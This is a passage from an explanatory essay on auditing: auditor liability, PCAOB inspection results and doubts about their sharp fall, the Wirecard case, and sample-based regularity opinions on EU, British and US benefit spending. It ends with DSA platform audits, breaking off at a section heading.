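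American regulators therefore look at the auditor's conduct. The SEC can punish an accountant for "improper professional conduct", which its rules define as a knowing or reckless breach of professional standards, a single highly unreasonable act when the accountant should have known that extra care was needed, or repeated unreasonable acts that suggest incompetence. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, an SEC staff statement from October 2022, describes recent cases in which auditors allegedly ignored red flags and contradictory information and failed to get sufficient appropriate evidence.

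The SEC can censure accountants or bar them from auditing listed companies. The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar individuals, and cancel a firm's registration, which ends its work for listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally capped PCAOB fines per violation at $100,000 for an individual and $2 million for a firm, or $750,000 and $15 million for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct. All four caps have since risen with inflation.

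Investors who sue an auditor to recover their losses usually have to prove more than carelessness. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a Chicago brokerage lost money in a fraud by its president, who allowed nobody else to open his mail. They argued that a competent auditor would have discovered the mail rule, and then the fraud. The US Supreme Court held that damages under the main law against securities fraud require an intent to deceive, not just negligence. Lower courts generally accept recklessness as well.

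The law is stricter when a company uses audited accounts to sell new securities to the public. Investors then don't have to prove intent, and the auditor has to show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts. An auditor who can show this is not liable, even if their opinion was wrong.

### Whether a signature changes the audit

Supporters of personal signatures expect a partner whose name is on the report to take more care. Two researchers quoted in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reason that greater accountability may lead the partner and the team to do more work.

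Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after Britain began requiring engagement partners to sign audit reports. They also compared the British companies with matched companies in the United States and the rest of Europe. One of their measures was *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are the part of profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale on credit. They are abnormal when they are larger than is usual for that kind of company, which can mean that managers are inflating profit.

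In the first year of the rule, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies met an earnings threshold, which suggests less manipulation to reach a target. Auditors gave more qualified opinions, and reported earnings became more informative. Audit fees also rose, possibly because partners did more work or wanted to be paid for the personal risk.

The first signed reports appeared in 2009, during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Carcello and Li's comparison with other countries helps rule out those other reasons, but only if the crisis affected British companies and their auditors in much the same way as those in the comparison countries.

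The Netherlands, which had no tradition of partner signatures, had introduced them earlier. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the change, with Britain, which did not yet have a rule, as a control. They found no substantial change on any of several measures. To check whether they had missed an effect for lack of data, they also calculated how large an effect their study could have detected, and concluded that an economically significant one was unlikely.

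Later evidence has not settled the matter. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, found that the British rule improved the information available to financial analysts, partly through better audits. But Liu studied the same rule in the same country, so the finding does not show that the effect would appear elsewhere. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, which uses American data, describes the earlier findings as mixed. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* criticises the PCAOB for choosing the name over the signature with little supporting theory or evidence.

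Requiring partners to sign may have improved British audits, but Blay and colleagues' results are a good reason not to expect the same everywhere. Either way, naming the partner helps disciplinary bodies know whom to question and lets investors see which other companies the partner has audited.

### What the inspectors find

In the United States, PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. They choose some of each firm's audits and review selected parts of the working papers. Part I.A of their public report lists the most serious findings, in which the firm signed its opinion on the accounts or on the company's controls without enough good evidence to support it.

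The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. The next table shows how many of the inspected audits had Part I.A findings, using figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

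| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four** | **59 of 230 (26%)** | **50 of 255 (20%)** | **20 of 256 (8%)** |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
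| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

In 2023, Big Four partners signed about a quarter of the inspected opinions without enough evidence. EY attributes its 5% failure rate, its lowest ever, to a $1 billion investment in technology and people, including more use of AI and data analytics.

### Whether the fall to 8% is real

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School, September 2026) gives reasons to doubt the latest figures. The author first rules out luck, estimating with help from the AI model Claude that the chance of random variation explaining the improvement is 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together.

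These are the chances of a fall this large if the true rate had not changed. An exact test on EY's counts gives a somewhat higher chance, about 1 in 3,600, but luck is still a poor explanation for the fall.

The author calculates that if the Big Four had continued to improve at the pace of recent years, their deficiency rate in 2025 would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, instead of 8%. Even with a true rate of 14%, the chance of finding 20 or fewer deficient audits out of 256 would be about 1 in 600. So either the audits or the inspections must have changed in some way beyond the earlier trend.

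The author is suspicious of the inspections. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. One large law firm told clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. The PCAOB published the previous year's results with a press release and a staff study of the improvement, but offered no such explanation this time.

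The dates of the reports also looked odd. In 2025 all four were dated the same day in February. In 2026 KPMG's and Deloitte's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, and the PCAOB published them all on August 13. A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report with the board, and can later ask the SEC to review the final one. The author thinks PwC or EY may have persuaded the board to remove findings. An appeal to the SEC is less likely, because the PCAOB would normally publish a redacted report while the SEC considered the appeal, and none appeared.

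The author admits that this means "piling one speculation on top of another", but considers it even more speculative to assume that all four firms made huge improvements at once.

Some of the evidence fits the theory poorly. Deloitte had the same 5% rate as EY, but its report was among the first to be dated, so a long dispute cannot explain its result. To bring a 14% rate down to 8%, the board would have had to remove about 16 findings. Deficiency rates also fell, though less steeply, at BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence than the Big Four. Ho and Flook write that preliminary findings had already pointed to improvement in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026.

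Inspections may still have become less strict in general. The PCAOB inspected 312 audits at the six firms in both years, so its cuts did not reduce the number inspected, but inspectors with less time or less support from their superiors could have examined each audit less thoroughly. That would have lowered the rate at all six firms without showing up in the dates.

In October the PCAOB's staff published a report on the 2025 inspections. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of firms. This partly answers the complaint about silence, but the inspectors' own account can't settle whether they have become more lenient. The audit committees of the Big Four's clients are better placed to check. The law keeps draft reports from the public, but lets a firm show its findings to a client's audit committee.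 The post suggests that committees ask their auditor what changed between the draft and the final version, and why.

The audit profession had set out its own position in August. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) presents the lower rates as evidence of "meaningful progress". It also warns that inspected audits may not represent a firm's overall work, and that results may not be comparable from year to year. The second warning undermines the claim of progress, because a lower rate is not evidence of progress if the years can't be compared. The Center also describes deficiencies at the six firms as "declining 13%". The rate fell by about 13 percentage points, from 26% to 12.5%, and the number of deficient audits more than halved, from 81 to 39.

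The evidence so far does not show how much of the fall reflects better auditing, and future results may not help much either. The new board plans to inspect firms' systems of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today. Inspectors would then rely on a firm's controls much as an auditor relies on a company's. But the auditor still tests some transactions, and inspectors who stopped opening individual audit files would have no similar check.

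### What a deficiency rate can't show

PCAOB inspectors choose audits largely by risk and only a few at random. This is a sensible way to find bad audits, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 100 of them risky. Its auditors gather too little evidence in 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the others, so 75 audits (7.5%) are deficient. The table shows the deficiency rates inspectors could expect to report if they inspected 64 of these audits.

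| Audits inspected | Deficient audits expected | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 48 risky, 16 others | 15.2 | 24% |
| 16 risky, 48 others | 7.2 | 11% |
| 64 at random | 4.8 | 7.5% |

If the inspectors used the first selection one year and the second the next, the reported rate would fall by more than half even though the firm's work had not changed. The Columbia post therefore suggests asking the PCAOB whether it changed its selection between 2024 and 2025.

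Inspectors also review only part of each audit. At Deloitte, they reviewed revenue more often than any other area, but still in only 51 of the 64 audits. When an audit has no findings, it means the inspectors found nothing seriously wrong in the parts they reviewed.

International figures show the opposite trend. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members each year on their inspections of the six largest global networks. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35% of inspected audits had at least one finding in the 2025 survey, up from 34% the year before and 26% in 2022. The rate was 47% in 2014. IFIAR called the recent increases "a troubling trend".

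The 35% and the 8% do not show that audits elsewhere are four times as likely to be deficient as American ones. Members from 52 jurisdictions contributed to the IFIAR survey, and each selects its own audits and decides what to record as a finding. The PCAOB's 8% counts only Part I.A findings at four firms. The American rate at BDO and Grant Thornton, which belong to two of the networks IFIAR covers, is also about a third. The PCAOB is a member of IFIAR, so the two sets of figures may overlap.

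A deficiency rate also doesn't measure how often accounts are wrong. If the manufacturer's auditor needed 60 vouchers and examined 20, the audit was deficient, but managers may still have signed every voucher. According to the Center for Audit Quality, only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a *restatement*, in which a company withdraws its published accounts and corrects them.

One in 312 is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how often audit opinions fail. If these audits were a random sample, the calculation used for vouchers would give an upper limit of 1.5%, but they were selected by risk, which should make the figure too high. Relying on restatements makes it too low, because they include only errors that someone has discovered and the company has admitted. Inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence and do not audit the company again, so a well-hidden fraud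 can pass through an audit and an inspection without adding to either statistic.

### Wirecard

For years, EY gave clean opinions on the accounts of Wirecard, a German card-payment processor that was committing fraud. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash existed. The money was supposedly in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but the banks said the documents showing the deposits were false. Wirecard admitted the cash probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

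The missing money made up about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet and was recorded in a handful of accounts. Any sensible sampling plan would have selected those accounts with certainty, so testing more of the recorded items would have added nothing. Matching all of Wirecard's records against each other would not have helped either if the false records agreed, as those of the manufacturer's invented customers did.

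The failure was in the evidence for the items the auditor did examine, which makes it a case of non-sampling risk. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for several years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore to confirm up to €1 billion that Wirecard said it held there. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly looked after the money. A direct reply from the bank would have been better evidence than thousands of additional invoices. The SEC's staff likewise tell auditors not to respond to a fraud risk merely by increasing the sample size.

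The German chamber of public accountants (WPK) has published a judgment that appears to concern the case, although the published text gives only the parties' initials. As quoted by the WPK (2026), an accountant appointed to a special investigation could not understand how the auditor could have given an unqualified opinion on the 2016 accounts, and believed there had been serious failings ("schweren Versäumnissen"). The claimants wanted to know what was in the auditor's working files for 2016 to 2019, because without them they would find it hard to show whether the auditor had been careless or skilfully deceived.

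In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public interest entities. The fine was tiny compared with the missing €1.9 billion, but the ban threatened EY's future business.

Investors have had more difficulty. About 50,000 shareholders registered claims of some €8.5 billion against Wirecard's estate, which holds about €650 million. In November 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, decided that the shareholders could not claim as ordinary creditors (Fiedler, 2025, *BGH*). This left EY as the obvious party to sue.

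Thousands of Wirecard claimants hoped a model case in Munich would settle the main questions about EY for all of them. The Munich court ruled in February 2025 that the claims against EY did not belong in the model case, and the BGH confirmed this in October 2026 (Abendzeitung, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). *Wirecard* (Schebitz, 2026) explains that the old version of the law on model cases does not cover claims against the auditor. The BGH had already taken a similar view of a lawsuit by one of Wirecard's lenders. A lower court had suspended the lender's claim to wait for the model case, and the BGH held the suspension inadmissible, according to a note by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026).

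The October ruling is procedural and does not decide whether EY is liable. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard (2026)* reports that investors' lawyers welcomed the decision and want to resume the suspended individual lawsuits. Courts may therefore have to examine EY's work one claim at a time, more than six years after the collapse. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former managers, including its chief executive, Markus Braun, began in December 2022. After more than 300 days of hearings, the judges plan to give their verdict on January 14, 2027, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Wirecard* (2026).

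### The expectation gap

After a collapse like Wirecard's, people ask how the auditor could have missed the problems, and auditors reply that an audit opinion is not a guarantee. The *expectation gap* is accountants' term for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what the auditor promises. In 1993 the New Zealand researcher Brenda Porter divided it into three parts, which call for different remedies.

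Some of what people expect from audits is unreasonable, such as the belief that a clean opinion means the company is safe to invest in or free of fraud. Only better explanation can correct these expectations. Other expectations are reasonable but go beyond what the standards require, and standard setters could meet them by requiring more. Auditors also sometimes fail to do what the standards already require, which inspection and discipline can address.

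Auditors have an incentive to put every failure in the first group. The SEC's staff reported "particularly troubling feedback" that auditors often begin discussing fraud by saying what they are not required to do. The staff feared that this attitude could make them less sceptical and so less likely to detect fraud. They pointed out that the duty to obtain reasonable assurance covers material misstatements from fraud as well as from error.

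The auditors' argument is still partly right. Suppose 4,000 listed companies receive clean opinions each year and 1% of those opinions are wrong, even though every auditor followed the standards. Then 40 companies will have materially misstated accounts, and newspapers will write about the worst of them, not the other 3,960 companies. Reasonable assurance allows for such failures, but it does not excuse an auditor who skips a basic check on one of the largest balances in the accounts.

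## Sample-based opinions on government payments

An organisation can report a payment correctly even if it had no right to make it. If a ministry gives a €1 million grant to a company that did not qualify and records it as such, the accounts are right but the payment is irregular. Auditors of public money therefore often give a separate opinion on *regularity*, or whether payments followed the relevant laws and rules. They check a sample of payments to estimate how much money was paid in breach of the rules.

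### The European Court of Auditors' statement of assurance

The European Court of Auditors (ECA) is the EU's external auditor. Every year it gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, a statement of assurance on the EU's accounts, revenue and spending. *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that the statement for 2025 contains four opinions. The accounts and the revenue each received a clean opinion. Spending from the ordinary budget received an adverse opinion for the seventh year in a row, with an estimated 3.8% of the money paid in error. The EU's pandemic recovery fund received a qualified opinion.

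The European Court of Auditors (ECA) uses monetary unit sampling, so a large payment is more likely to be selected than a small one. It audited 812 transactions for 2024, according to its *Annual report on the EU budget* (2025). The sample leaves out advances because the recipient has not yet spent the money, so there is no spending to check. Auditors check whether the recipient and the project were eligible, whether the recipient calculated the costs properly, and whether everyone followed the rules, including those on public contracts. If a payment fails any of these checks, the ECA counts an error.

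The ECA's error rate is a poor measure of waste. The EU helped pay for a biogas plant in France, and the company that received the grant skipped the required market consultation and gave the construction contract to a member of its own industrial group. The ECA counted this as an error, although the plant is in use. The ECA has also reported on port facilities built with little regard to how much freight would pass through them, and such spending can still comply with the rules. The error rate does not measure fraud either. The ECA's audit of 2024 spending had found seven suspected frauds by the time it published the results.

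The European Court of Auditors (ECA) projects the errors in its sample to all the spending the sample covers and compares the result with a materiality threshold of 2%, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, also uses. The ranges below come from the ECA's *2024 EU audit in brief*.

| Year | Estimated error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.7% | 1.8–3.6% |
| 2021 | 3.0% | 2.2–3.8% |
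| 2022 | 4.2% | 3.1–5.3% |
| 2023 | 5.6% | 4.4–6.8% |
| 2024 | 3.6% | 2.6–4.6% |

If the estimate for 2025 is about as precise as the one for 2024, its range is roughly 2.8% to 4.8%, all of it above the threshold. The rise from 3.6% to 3.8% is much smaller than the margin of error and may be due to chance. The fall from 5.6% to 3.6% is harder to attribute to chance, since sampling error alone would produce a change that large only about 1% of the time.

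The interval for 2020 starts below the 2% materiality threshold, so that year's sample did not quite rule out an immaterial error rate, but the ECA still gave an adverse opinion. A company auditor could not have given a clean opinion either, because the upper limit was far above the threshold. However, the word "adverse" suggests that the error is large and widespread, which is a stronger claim than saying that the auditor cannot show it is small.

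A change of method also complicates the comparison between years. The European Court of Auditors' *Gada pārskati* (2026), the Latvian edition of the 2025 report, notes that a new way of quantifying errors in public contracts slightly lowered the estimated error rate, which would otherwise have risen a little more. Although the rate rose, the estimated sum paid in error fell from about €6 billion to about €5 billion, because the 2024 rate applied to €167.9 billion of spending and the 2025 rate to €130.8 billion.

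The opinion is adverse rather than qualified because the ECA considers the errors pervasive. In 2024 it split the spending into two parts. About €116 billion went through schemes with complicated rules, mostly schemes that reimburse costs, and had an error rate of 5.2%. That is about €6 billion, or practically all the estimated error. The other €52 billion, which included staff salaries and most direct payments to farmers, had an error rate below the 2% threshold. In 2025 the highest rate was 6.6%, for the *cohesion* funds that support regional development and jobs. The rate for agriculture and the environment was 3.9%, up from 2.6%.

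The ECA's 27 members, one from each EU country, adopt the report together. The president, currently Tony Murphy, signs the statement of assurance on their behalf, and the auditors who examined the payments do not sign it.

### The Commission's objection to the count

The Commission's own estimates are usually lower. For 2024, its figures for cohesion and for spending outside the EU were below the lower bounds of the ECA's confidence intervals. The ECA attributes the differences partly to the two bodies' different roles and partly to weaknesses in the checks behind the Commission's figures, which it regards as minimum estimates.

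Part of the disagreement is about when to measure error. The ECA measures error in the year's accepted spending, but many EU programmes run for seven years or more, and the Commission and the member states continue to check claims and recover money long after paying them. The European Commission's *Annual Management and Performance Report for the EU Budget* (2026) therefore gives one estimate of the risk when the money is paid and another of the risk that will remain when the programme closes. Both estimates are legitimate, but someone deciding whether to check a payment needs the first.

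The second figure also depends on corrections that may not happen. The Commission put the preventive and corrective measures of 2025 at €9 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Auditors flag 3.8% spending errors as EU budget delivers science, recovery reforms* (2026). This total is not comparable with the €5 billion of estimated error remaining in the payments the ECA covered, because it includes suspended payments and corrections to earlier years' spending.

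The two institutions have also long disagreed about how much of a payment to count when a public authority breaks the rules on awarding contracts. The ECA traditionally counted the whole payment if the breach was serious enough to have affected who won. The Commission's guidelines for recovering money set deductions of 5%, 10%, 25% or 100%, depending on the breach. In a sample of 800 payments selected in proportion to their size, one payment counted in full adds 0.125 percentage points to the overall rate, while the same payment counted at 25% adds about 0.03. Sixteen such cases would make a difference of 1.5 points, which could move a rate across the threshold.

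Neither answer is obviously right. If the wrong company won the contract, the whole payment had no legal basis. But the authority would have had to pay someone to build the road, so the loss to taxpayers may be only the difference between two bids. The first argument suits an opinion on whether payments were lawful, and the second suits a claim for repayment. After the 2024 report, the two institutions were in talks about aligning their calculations, according to European Interest's *Commission pledges more alignment with auditors on EU budget checks*.

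### Fewer rules, fewer errors

Under the recovery fund, formally the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU pays member states for reaching agreed milestones and targets, such as passing a reform or renovating a set number of buildings, regardless of what each one cost. The payment does not depend on whether the spending followed EU and national rules, although breaches of those rules are the main source of error in the ordinary budget.

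The ECA therefore checks whether countries reached their targets. For 2024 it examined 395 milestones and targets and found problems with a financial effect in 12 of them. It gives no overall error rate for the fund and does not consider the results comparable with those for the ordinary budget.

The Commission has proposed a similar model for much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget. If the member states and Parliament agree, reported error could fall sharply even if no one spends the money more carefully, because some of the conditions that payments now break would no longer apply. Murphy worries about the conditions that remain. In 2025 the auditors found payment requests in which the targets had changed without explanation, and Murphy called adjusting targets to match actual progress "very risky". For example, a country that promised to renovate 1,000 buildings and finished only 700 would meet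 its target if the target were first lowered to 700.

### Britain's benefit payments

In Britain the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), signs the audit opinions on government departments in their own name. Parliament votes money for particular purposes, so each opinion also covers regularity, meaning whether the department spent the money as Parliament intended and in line with the law. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits and the State Pension, received a qualified opinion on regularity for 37 years running, from 1988–89 to 2024–25. The opinion on the figures in its 2024–25 accounts was clean.

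The qualification covers benefits other than the State Pension. The State Pension makes up nearly half of the spending but has few errors, because entitlement depends mainly on age and contribution records. Entitlement to Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, depends on earnings, savings, rent and who lives in the household, any of which can change from month to month.

DWP staff, rather than the NAO, draw the main sample. They select claims at random from those in payment, contact the claimants, and work out what each should have received. The NAO then audits the department's method and a selection of its reviews. If a claimant stops responding and lets the benefit lapse, the department generally counts the award as an overpayment, for much the same reason that a company auditor counts a missing voucher as a deviation. Some of those people may have been entitled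 to the money but found the review too much trouble.

| DWP benefits | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid, all benefits | about £9.7 billion | £9.5 billion (3.3%) |
| Overpaid, Universal Credit only | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| Underpaid, all benefits | about £1.1 billion | £1.2 billion (0.4%) |

Underpayments matter to the audit opinion as well as overpayments. If a claimant receives £50 less than the law provides, the payment is irregular, even though the mistake saves the government money.

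Since 2024 the department's underpayment figure has included only underpayments caused by its own mistakes. If a claimant receives too little because they forgot to report a child or a rent increase, the shortfall is counted separately as *unfulfilled eligibility*, which amounts to more than £3 billion a year. The distinction makes sense for a legal opinion, because an official who pays the right amount on the facts reported has followed the rules. The total amount that failed to reach the people it was meant for is the sum of the two figures.

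An overall rate can also hide serious errors that affect a small group. In 2021 the NAO reported that the department had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners, mostly women, by more than £1 billion through mistakes dating back to 1985. The underpayments averaged over £7,000 each but were a small fraction of one percent of State Pension spending over those decades, and the pension remained the part of the accounts that auditors did not qualify.

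### Food assistance in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 42 million Americans buy food. The federal government has traditionally paid for all the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies and for how much. States therefore have little financial reason to be careful, so the federal government measures each state's mistakes through a system called *quality control*.

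Every month each state draws a random sample of households that received benefits. State reviewers interview each household, check its income, rent and other circumstances, and recalculate the benefit. Federal reviewers then recheck part of the sample, and the Department of Agriculture uses the differences between the two reviews to adjust the state's error rate. The department publishes the rates each summer without an audit opinion.

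The *payment error rate* adds overpayments and underpayments together. If one household receives $100 too much and another $100 too little, the state has made $200 of errors even though its total spending is correct. Small differences do not count. The limit in fiscal year 2024 was $56 a month, so paying $350 to a household entitled to $300 counted as correct, while paying $360 counted as a $60 error. The national rate that year was 10.93%, with 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments. South Dakota had the lowest rate among the states, at 3.28%, and Alaska the highest, at 24.66%.

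For years a state owed a penalty only if, two years in a row, there was a 95% statistical probability that its error rate exceeded 105% of the national average. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on July 4, 2025, adds a much larger charge. As enacted, it makes states pay part of the benefits from October 2027, in proportion to their error rates.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
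|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The new rule uses the estimated error rate with no allowance for sampling error. Suppose a state pays out $1 billion a year, its true error rate is 5.8%, and its sample has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is plausible for about 1,000 cases. The state then has a 39% chance of a measured rate of 6% or more, which would bring a bill of $50 million. A state with a true rate of 6.2% has the same chance of paying nothing. A sliding scale would have reduced this problem, because a small sampling error would change the bill only slightly.

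The law also lets states with error rates of about 13.3% or more delay their payments by up to two years. A state at 13% may therefore owe 15% of its benefit costs in a year when a state at 14% owes nothing. Congress presumably wanted to give the worst performers time to improve, but until the delay ends, a state just below the threshold would owe less if it made more mistakes.

States have distorted the measurement before, when much less money was at stake. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that the process understated the error rate because states had used reviews and consultants to report fewer errors. The department published a national rate of 3.66% for 2014, none for 2015 or 2016, and, after tightening its procedures, 6.30% for 2017. Much of the apparent rise may have come from more honest counting. Several states and a consultant later paid to settle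 federal allegations about biased reviews. Federal rechecks make cheating harder, but a state's reviewers now know that finding one more error could cost their employer tens of millions of dollars.

### People wrongly refused

All three systems start from a list of payments, which omits anyone who should have received money but got none. Company auditors have the same difficulty with debts missing from the ledger.

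| | Overpayments | Underpayments | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECA | In the error rate | Not under its definition of error | Not counted |
| DWP | In the overpayment rate | In a separate rate, if the department caused them | Not counted |
| SNAP | In the payment error rate | In the payment error rate | In a separate rate with no dollar amount |

The ECA counts a payment as an error only if the EU made it in breach of the conditions for payment. If an official rejects a valid application from a farmer or researcher, the EU pays nothing, so the ECA counts no error.

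SNAP comes closest to covering such people. States draw a second sample from households that they turned down, cut off or suspended, and reviewers check whether the decision was correct and whether the state followed the proper procedure. The resulting *case and procedural error rate* counts both kinds of mistake together, so correctly refusing a household but sending it a misleading letter counts as an error. The rate doesn't affect the state's share of costs under the 2025 law, and it leaves out people who gave up before applying.

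This gap lets agencies improve their error rates by denying payments to eligible people. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 people the same amount each, and 500 of them are not entitled to it, an error rate of 5%. The agency then requires an extra document from everyone. It stops paying 400 of the ineligible people, but also 900 eligible people who cannot find the document.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
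| People paid | 10,000 | 8,700 |
| Paid but not entitled | 500 | 100 |
| Entitled but refused | 0 | 900 |
| Official error rate | 5% | 1.1% |
| All wrong decisions | 500 | 1,000 |

The official rate falls by more than three quarters while the number of wrong decisions doubles. This can happen without anyone at the agency intending it, because staff who hear about overpayments every year but never about refusals will tend to ask for more proof.

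Auditors could also sample refusals, provided the agency keeps a list of them. Checking refusals is harder than checking payments. The file may contain only a half-finished form, so the reviewer has to find the applicant and establish facts that the agency never collected, and some applicants will not want further contact with the agency. Appeal results are a poor substitute for a sample because people who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't. British claimants win well over half of the disability benefit appeals that reach a hearing, but that success rate cannot be applied to all refusals.

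### What repeated bad opinions change

When an American company receives an adverse opinion, the SEC generally does not accept its accounts, and the company has to correct them. A government agency cannot stop paying pensions or farm subsidies while it improves its controls, and its funding comes from a legislature, not from investors who can sell their shares.

In the EU the main consequence is political. Each spring the European Parliament decides whether to grant the Commission *discharge*, a formal approval of how it carried out the budget. The ECA's report is a principal piece of evidence for that decision. Parliament refused discharge for the 1996 budget, and the whole Commission resigned in March 1999 after a further investigation into fraud and mismanagement. But Parliament granted discharge for every year from 2019 to 2023 despite adverse opinions on spending. It decided on the 2024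 budget on April 29, 2026, and the European Commission (2026) has since answered its remarks in a follow-up report that also covers issues such as delays in carrying out programmes.

Issuing favourable and unfavourable opinions together makes the unfavourable one easier to play down. The Commission highlights the clean opinion on the accounts, now in its 19th year. The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit* calls this cherry-picking, and criticises the ECA for presenting its opinions as if they had equal weight and giving no overall judgement. The complaint is fair, because citizens who read that the auditors have signed off the accounts will probably assume that the payments were proper too.

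Financial consequences have been slow even in cohesion spending, the area with the most error. Member states are supposed to recover misspent cohesion money, and the Commission is supposed to cut their funds if they do not. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission did not adopt its first decision to cut funds from the €404.8 billion cohesion budget for 2014–2020 until September 2025. It found weaknesses in both the legal rules and their application. Countries may have corrected some errors themselves to avoid a decision, which is how the system is meant to work, but cohesion spending still had an error rate of 6.6% in 2025.

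In Britain the department's most senior official has to explain the qualified opinion to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which publishes recommendations. The department loses no money as a result. It has recruited staff to recheck existing Universal Credit claims, and Parliament passed a law in 2025 that lets it obtain information from banks to find claimants with too much in savings. Even so, overpayments were 2.4% of spending in 2019–20, before the pandemic, and 3.3% five years later. The department can use the annual measurement to see which benefits and which kinds of error to work on. It is less clear whether qualifying the opinion for a 37th time had any further effect.

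An adverse opinion that recurs every year also does not show whether the error rate is falling. The European Court of Auditors (ECA) gave the same opinion when its estimated error rate was 5.6% as when it was 3.6%, a difference of billions of euros. The estimated rate and its range are more useful to a legislator than the opinion, but company auditors publish neither.

None of this proves that the opinions are useless, because nobody can observe what the error rate would have been without them. SNAP will provide a better test, since states just above and just below 6% will face very different bills. If their measured errors fall after 2027, researchers will also have to check the error rate for households refused benefits, to see whether the states became more accurate or only made benefits harder to get.

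## Audits of online platforms and AI companies

The European Union already requires algorithm audits that use the methods of financial auditing. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it complied with the Act. Compliance depends heavily on software, which helps decide what posts a platform removes, what it recommends and which adverts it shows to children. As in a financial audit, the auditor examines part of the evidence and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance, but the opinion covers dozens of legal duties instead of a set of accounts.

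### Financial audit terms in EU law

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* contains the detailed rules for these audits. It uses the vocabulary of financial auditing but changes the meanings of some terms.

| Term | Financial audit | DSA audit |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | A difference between the accounts and what the accounting rules require | An omission, misrepresentation or error in what the platform tells the auditor, or in the test environment it provides |
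| Inherent risk | An account's susceptibility to misstatement if there were no controls | The risk of non-compliance that comes from the service, its context or the obligation itself |
| Control risk | The risk that controls fail to prevent or catch a misstatement in time | The same, with the DSA meaning of misstatement |
| Detection risk | The risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement | The risk that the auditor misses a misstatement relevant to compliance |
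| Materiality threshold | The size or kind of misstatement that would matter to a reasonable user of the accounts | The point beyond which deviations or misstatements would reasonably affect the auditor's findings, conclusions and opinions |
| Reasonable assurance | High but not absolute | High but not absolute |

In the audit risk model, every factor concerns the same event, a misstatement in the accounts, so an auditor can multiply them. In the DSA version, inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the law, while control risk and detection risk concern false or missing information. A platform that takes three weeks to answer complaints, and truthfully tells its auditor so, may well have broken the law, but there is no misstatement for its controls to prevent or the auditor to detect. The auditor can use the three risks as a checklist, but multiplying them would not give the risk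 of a wrong opinion.

The definition of materiality is circular because it depends on what would affect the auditor's conclusions, and the auditor needs a materiality threshold to reach those conclusions. The auditor has to choose a threshold for each obligation before starting work and may express it in words rather than numbers.

### Rules on samples and tests

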